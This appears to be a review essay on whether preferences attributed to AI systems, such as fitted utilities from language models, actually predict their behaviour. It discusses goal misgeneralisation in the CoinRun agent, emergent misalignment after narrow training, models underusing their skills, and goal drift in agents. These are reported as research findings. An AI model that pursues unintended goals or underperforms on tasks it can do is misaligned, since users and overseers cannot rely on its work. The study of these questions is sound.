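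Reasoning did not make models more consistent in every study. Wang and colleagues' least predictable model, the DeepSeek one, was a reasoning model. Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, and the position bias grew. If we divide the bias by the weight each model gives to returns, we can express it as the extra expected return that would have the same effect on its choice:

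| Model | Value of being option A, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.9 points | 8.2 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.0 point | −1.9 points |

All four models also remained averse to risk, unlike Qwen3-4B in Tak and colleagues' study. The results do not directly conflict, because the tasks differed and prompting a model to explain itself is not the same as training it to reason. But we should measure the effect of reasoning for each model and task instead of assuming that reasoning reveals the model's true preferences.

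Tak and colleagues also tried to induce emotions through the prompt. When the prompt was meant to induce even mild fear, Qwen3-4B never gambled, whatever the expected gain, but its score on the axioms fell only modestly. This result, like the one with the simulated politicians, shows that a model can give fairly coherent answers even when the prompt determines what they are.

### Emergent values or artefacts of the question

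Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger. *Randomness, Not Representation* concludes that models largely construct their answers in response to how they are asked.

Some of the results are hard to explain if the questions create the preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations while it read about that outcome, with no second option to compare. In larger models, these predictions fitted the model's choices almost as well as utilities estimated directly from its answers. In simple two-step scenarios, larger models also valued an intermediate state roughly according to the outcomes it was likely to produce. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

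However, these results do not show that the model itself wants the outcomes. A model that had learned how desirable most people consider each outcome would have similar activations, would know that hard work helps people get promoted, and would rank the outcomes similarly in every language. Larger models' utilities are increasingly similar to each other, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. This similarity could reflect either shared values or shared knowledge of what people value.

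Estimated preferences are most likely to be artefacts when they involve close comparisons or exact trade-offs, which the exchange rates between lives depend on. The position of the options, the wording of the question and the presence of irrelevant options all affect these estimates. Large differences are much less likely to be artefacts, since a preference for avoiding an asteroid is unlikely to depend on which label comes first. We could be fairly confident that the route planner ranks a six-minute trip above an hour's detour, but not that it values a saved minute at exactly twice a wider pavement. To learn whether it wants short trips or only reports that they are better, we would have to check whether the ranking affects the routes it plans when nobody asks for its preferences.

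## Checking whether an attributed preference predicts behaviour

The preference that best predicts a trained system's behaviour can differ from the reward its developers used. So even if developers rewarded the route planner for short trips, we still need to check whether a preference for short trips predicts its behaviour.

### Why the training reward is not enough

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers later placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

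This agent makes a mistake whenever it runs past the coin if we judge it by the training reward, but it is competent if we judge it by a reward for moving right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: in a new situation, the agent keeps its abilities but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. To distinguish this from incompetence, they compare how well the agent's route is predicted by assuming that it is pursuing some reward function and by assuming that it is following a fixed policy with no goal. In a small grid, they found a probability above 99.9% that a simulated agent was pursuing a goal when it went to where its goal used to be. The probability was 7% for an agent that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere.

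On the training levels, an agent that wants the coin behaves the same way as one that wants to move right, so watching the agent there would not have revealed the problem. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability. Moving the coin separates these two goals but does not rule out others, such as wanting to reach the wall. To test for that goal, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

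We also need to know how often an agent would get the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from a preference for coins.

More varied training makes goal misgeneralisation less likely. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to pursue them anywhere. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on the cheese's usual location until they varied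 its position over quite a large area.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) generalises the problem. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies throughout training, and proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent with the wrong goal. A nearly ambiguous environment can also be a problem. If only one level in 1,000 separated the coin from the end of the level, an agent that ignored coins would lose at most about 0.1% of the average reward, so training might never correct it.

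One remedy is to train the agent to minimise its largest expected regret, which gives weight to those rare levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find a policy that minimises this regret.

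The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin agent to explain how AI systems can acquire unintended goals. Language models can also generalise unexpectedly. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work in which further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, made a model behave badly on many others. An observer who knew every training example could still attribute the wrong preferences to the model.

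### Whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer

Utilities fitted to a language model's answers have a similar weakness, because they may predict only more answers of the same kind. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether such utilities also predict how well a model performs. The utilities of their seven models accurately predicted held-out choices. The rankings were also sensible in that, for any given country, religion or species, the models almost always ranked saving more lives above saving fewer.

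They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models compared the two texts in both orders, without seeing the outcomes.

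Of the 8,400 pairs of texts, 3,865 had a winner. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of those, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for that text. Zhou and Ackerman widened the intervals for these combinations because testing all 28 without a correction would have given them about an even chance of at least one false positive.

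By itself, this result could mean that the judges could not recognise better work or that the models could not vary the quality of what they wrote. Zhou and Ackerman therefore tried other changes to the prompt. The table shows how often the first version named in each row won:

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome v. dispreferred one | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
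| Urged to make an effort v. not urged | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" v. "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome v. no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

Urging the models to make an effort reliably improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also made the incident reports 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two. The judges tended to favour longer texts, so their quality ratings partly reflected length, but this bias should have made any extra effort easier to detect.

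### Explanations for the missing effect

The incentives may have been too weak. If so, pairs with a larger gap in utility should have shown more of an effect. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the rate did not rise steadily with the gap, and the overall trend was indistinguishable from zero. Even an offer to save 1,000 lives did not produce better work than a competition with nothing at stake. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor was real, or that trying harder would help them win. This is less likely, because a sentence saying that the sponsor would fund a harmful outcome was enough to make their work worse.

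The models also had room to improve. Essays written in response to the call for effort had easily beaten those written with the ordinary prompt, but essays written for preferred outcomes beat them only 48.6% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also let the models reason before writing, in case they had not had the chance to consider what was at stake, and again found no effect.

Training might also block the effect, and this is harder to rule out. Developers want a model to do good work regardless of what depends on the work, and a model trained this way might have preferences that never affect its writing. Models sometimes have a measurable leaning that does not influence their decisions. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites research in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated jobs in a word task but did not systematically favour men when selecting candidates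 for those jobs. Training could also create a link between outcomes and effort. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so the poorer work may be a learned reaction to those causes.

Alternatively, the models may have no preferences in the relevant sense and only judge some outcomes to be better than others. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities do not act as incentives and that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Their evidence is strong for the tasks they tested, where the confidence interval excludes an average advantage of more than about four percentage points, but weaker for other behaviour. They cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the donation advice the models gave and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects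 on task performance.

A model that recommends the causes it ranks highly is doing some of what its supposed preference makes appropriate, which is all that Cherniak requires. So we could use its ranking to predict its recommendations but not its effort. Similarly, in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, every model appeared to care a lot about the environment when it answered separate questions about its preferences, but substantially less when it made choices in games.

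### Telling unwillingness from inability

A model may fail to act on a preference because it lacks the skill. Zhou and Ackerman addressed this by showing that the same models could write better when urged to. To score goal-directedness in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues instead worked out how well a model could do a task by separately testing each skill the task requires.

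In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set to build the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors in that test to simulate a model that measured just as carefully during the larger task and then picked the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

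Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 9 cm tall. The best tower is 17 cm, and two blocks picked at random make 15.3 cm on average. If the model's measuring errors would lead it to build the best tower 90% of the time and a 15 cm one otherwise, it could average 16.8 cm. If its real towers average 16.2 cm, its score is

(16.2 − 15.3) / (16.8 − 15.3) ≈ 0.6

so it has made about 60% of the improvement over chance that its skills allow.

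Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues tested eight models in early 2025. Most did not fully use their skills, and all measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Longer prompts did not explain the drop in measurements.

The scores also differed from raw task performance. GPT-4o built specified arrangements of blocks almost perfectly, but it did no better than less skilled models on a task that combined planning with building, so its score was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on the combined task, but they scored highly because they did about as well as their skills allowed.

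A low score does not show that a model has no preferences, because the score counts only progress towards the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short, for example, and a model that wanted to finish quickly would take too few measurements. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" made its towers taller, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them shorter, but even with encouragement it did far worse than it could have. The method also assumes that the model knows how to combine the skills. The researchers found from the logs that this was usually true, although in some tasks they had to remind models that their first idea might not be the best.

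### Judging an agent by its own map

An agent with the necessary skills may still fail because it misunderstands its situation. Raghu Arghal, Fade Chen and colleagues looked for such errors in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to find the shortest path through a grid to a goal square. The prompt showed the whole grid, so the model did not need to explore.

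Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to read the model's map of the grid from its activations. The network identified about 70% of squares correctly. It identified walls poorly, but on average it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their real positions. The researchers then calculated the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. The researchers infer that many of the failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of interest in the goal.

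This is plausible, but the 57.9% probably overstates how many mistakes the decoded map explains. There are only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good, so a mistake will sometimes be optimal on an inaccurate map by coincidence. The decoded map is also wrong in places where the model is right. From the figures in the paper, we can estimate how many of the model's moves were optimal on only one of the two maps:

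| Grid | Optimal only on the decoded map | Optimal only on the real grid |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 1% | 9% |
| 15 × 15 | 13% | 13% |

On the smallest grids, when only one map explained a move, that map was usually the real one. The decoded map explained more moves when the researchers allowed up to ten possible positions for the model and the goal. They take this as evidence that the model plans with an uncertain map, but allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as optimal.

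We also need evidence that the decoded map affects what the model does. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Changing a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but changing all the layers at once did, which suggests that the information is spread across them. Sobotka and colleagues had more success changing models' choices by altering their decoded beliefs about an opponent, so the map may be harder to alter.

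Arghal and colleagues could also partly decode the model's plans. After it had reasoned, they predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. Before it had reasoned, they predicted its next five moves correctly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But we can't infer the model's goal from its map or plans. They took the goal from the prompt, and some of the model's behaviour did not fit it. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67% of trials. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

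Finding a component that seems to represent value may not settle the question either. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose its actions and another, called the critic, that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the end wall, and a coin made no noticeable difference to them. Anyone who treated these estimates as the agent's preferences would have expected the agent to stop at the permeable wall, but it never did.

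### A worked check of one attribution

Suppose we think the route planner prefers short trips to long ones. We give it ordinary delivery requests that don't mention preferences, each with two equally safe routes. The shorter route comes first in half the requests, so a planner that chose at random, or always took the first route, would choose the shorter one about half the time. We then vary the planner's information, its ability, the stakes and the setting, with 100 requests for each version of a test. We fill in the last column of the table before we start, because afterwards we could explain away any result with some combination of false beliefs and planning faults.

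| What we vary | What we do | What would count against the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Report that the alley gate is locked, so that the canal road is now quicker | It still chooses the alley in most requests, although it gives the correct new times when asked |
| Ability | Test separately whether it can add up travel times and compare them, and work out how often it could find the shorter route | It chooses the shorter route fewer than 60 times, although its skills would allow at least 80 |
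| Stakes | Give it the travel times and raise the saving from one minute to ten | It does not choose the shorter route more often, although it had room to improve |
| Setting | Use a new town where the shorter routes have more turns, and repeat the test late in a long session | It chooses the shorter route fewer than 60 times, although it can still work out which one is shorter |

A planner that chose at random would have only about a 3% chance of picking the shorter route at least 60 times out of 100. If the route planner can find the shorter route only 55 times out of 100, a poor result is weak evidence about what it prefers. In the test of stakes, we tell the planner the travel times because a ten-minute difference is also easier to notice than a one-minute difference.

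Testing the planner in a new town guards against the CoinRun problem. In the old town, a planner that had learned to prefer routes with few turns would look as if it wanted short trips. The test includes a long session because agents can lose track of a goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model they tested drifted to some degree.

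We should also run each test with an explicit instruction to take the shortest route. If the planner does no better with the instruction, the test may be unable to detect a preference, and we should not treat the result as evidence against the attribution.

Finally, we could hide the shorter route so that the planner has to search the map three more times to find it. Suppose the planner passes all four tests but stops after one search, and searches thoroughly only when we tell it to. We could still predict that it will choose the shorter of two known routes, but we should not expect it to look for a shorter one unless someone asks.
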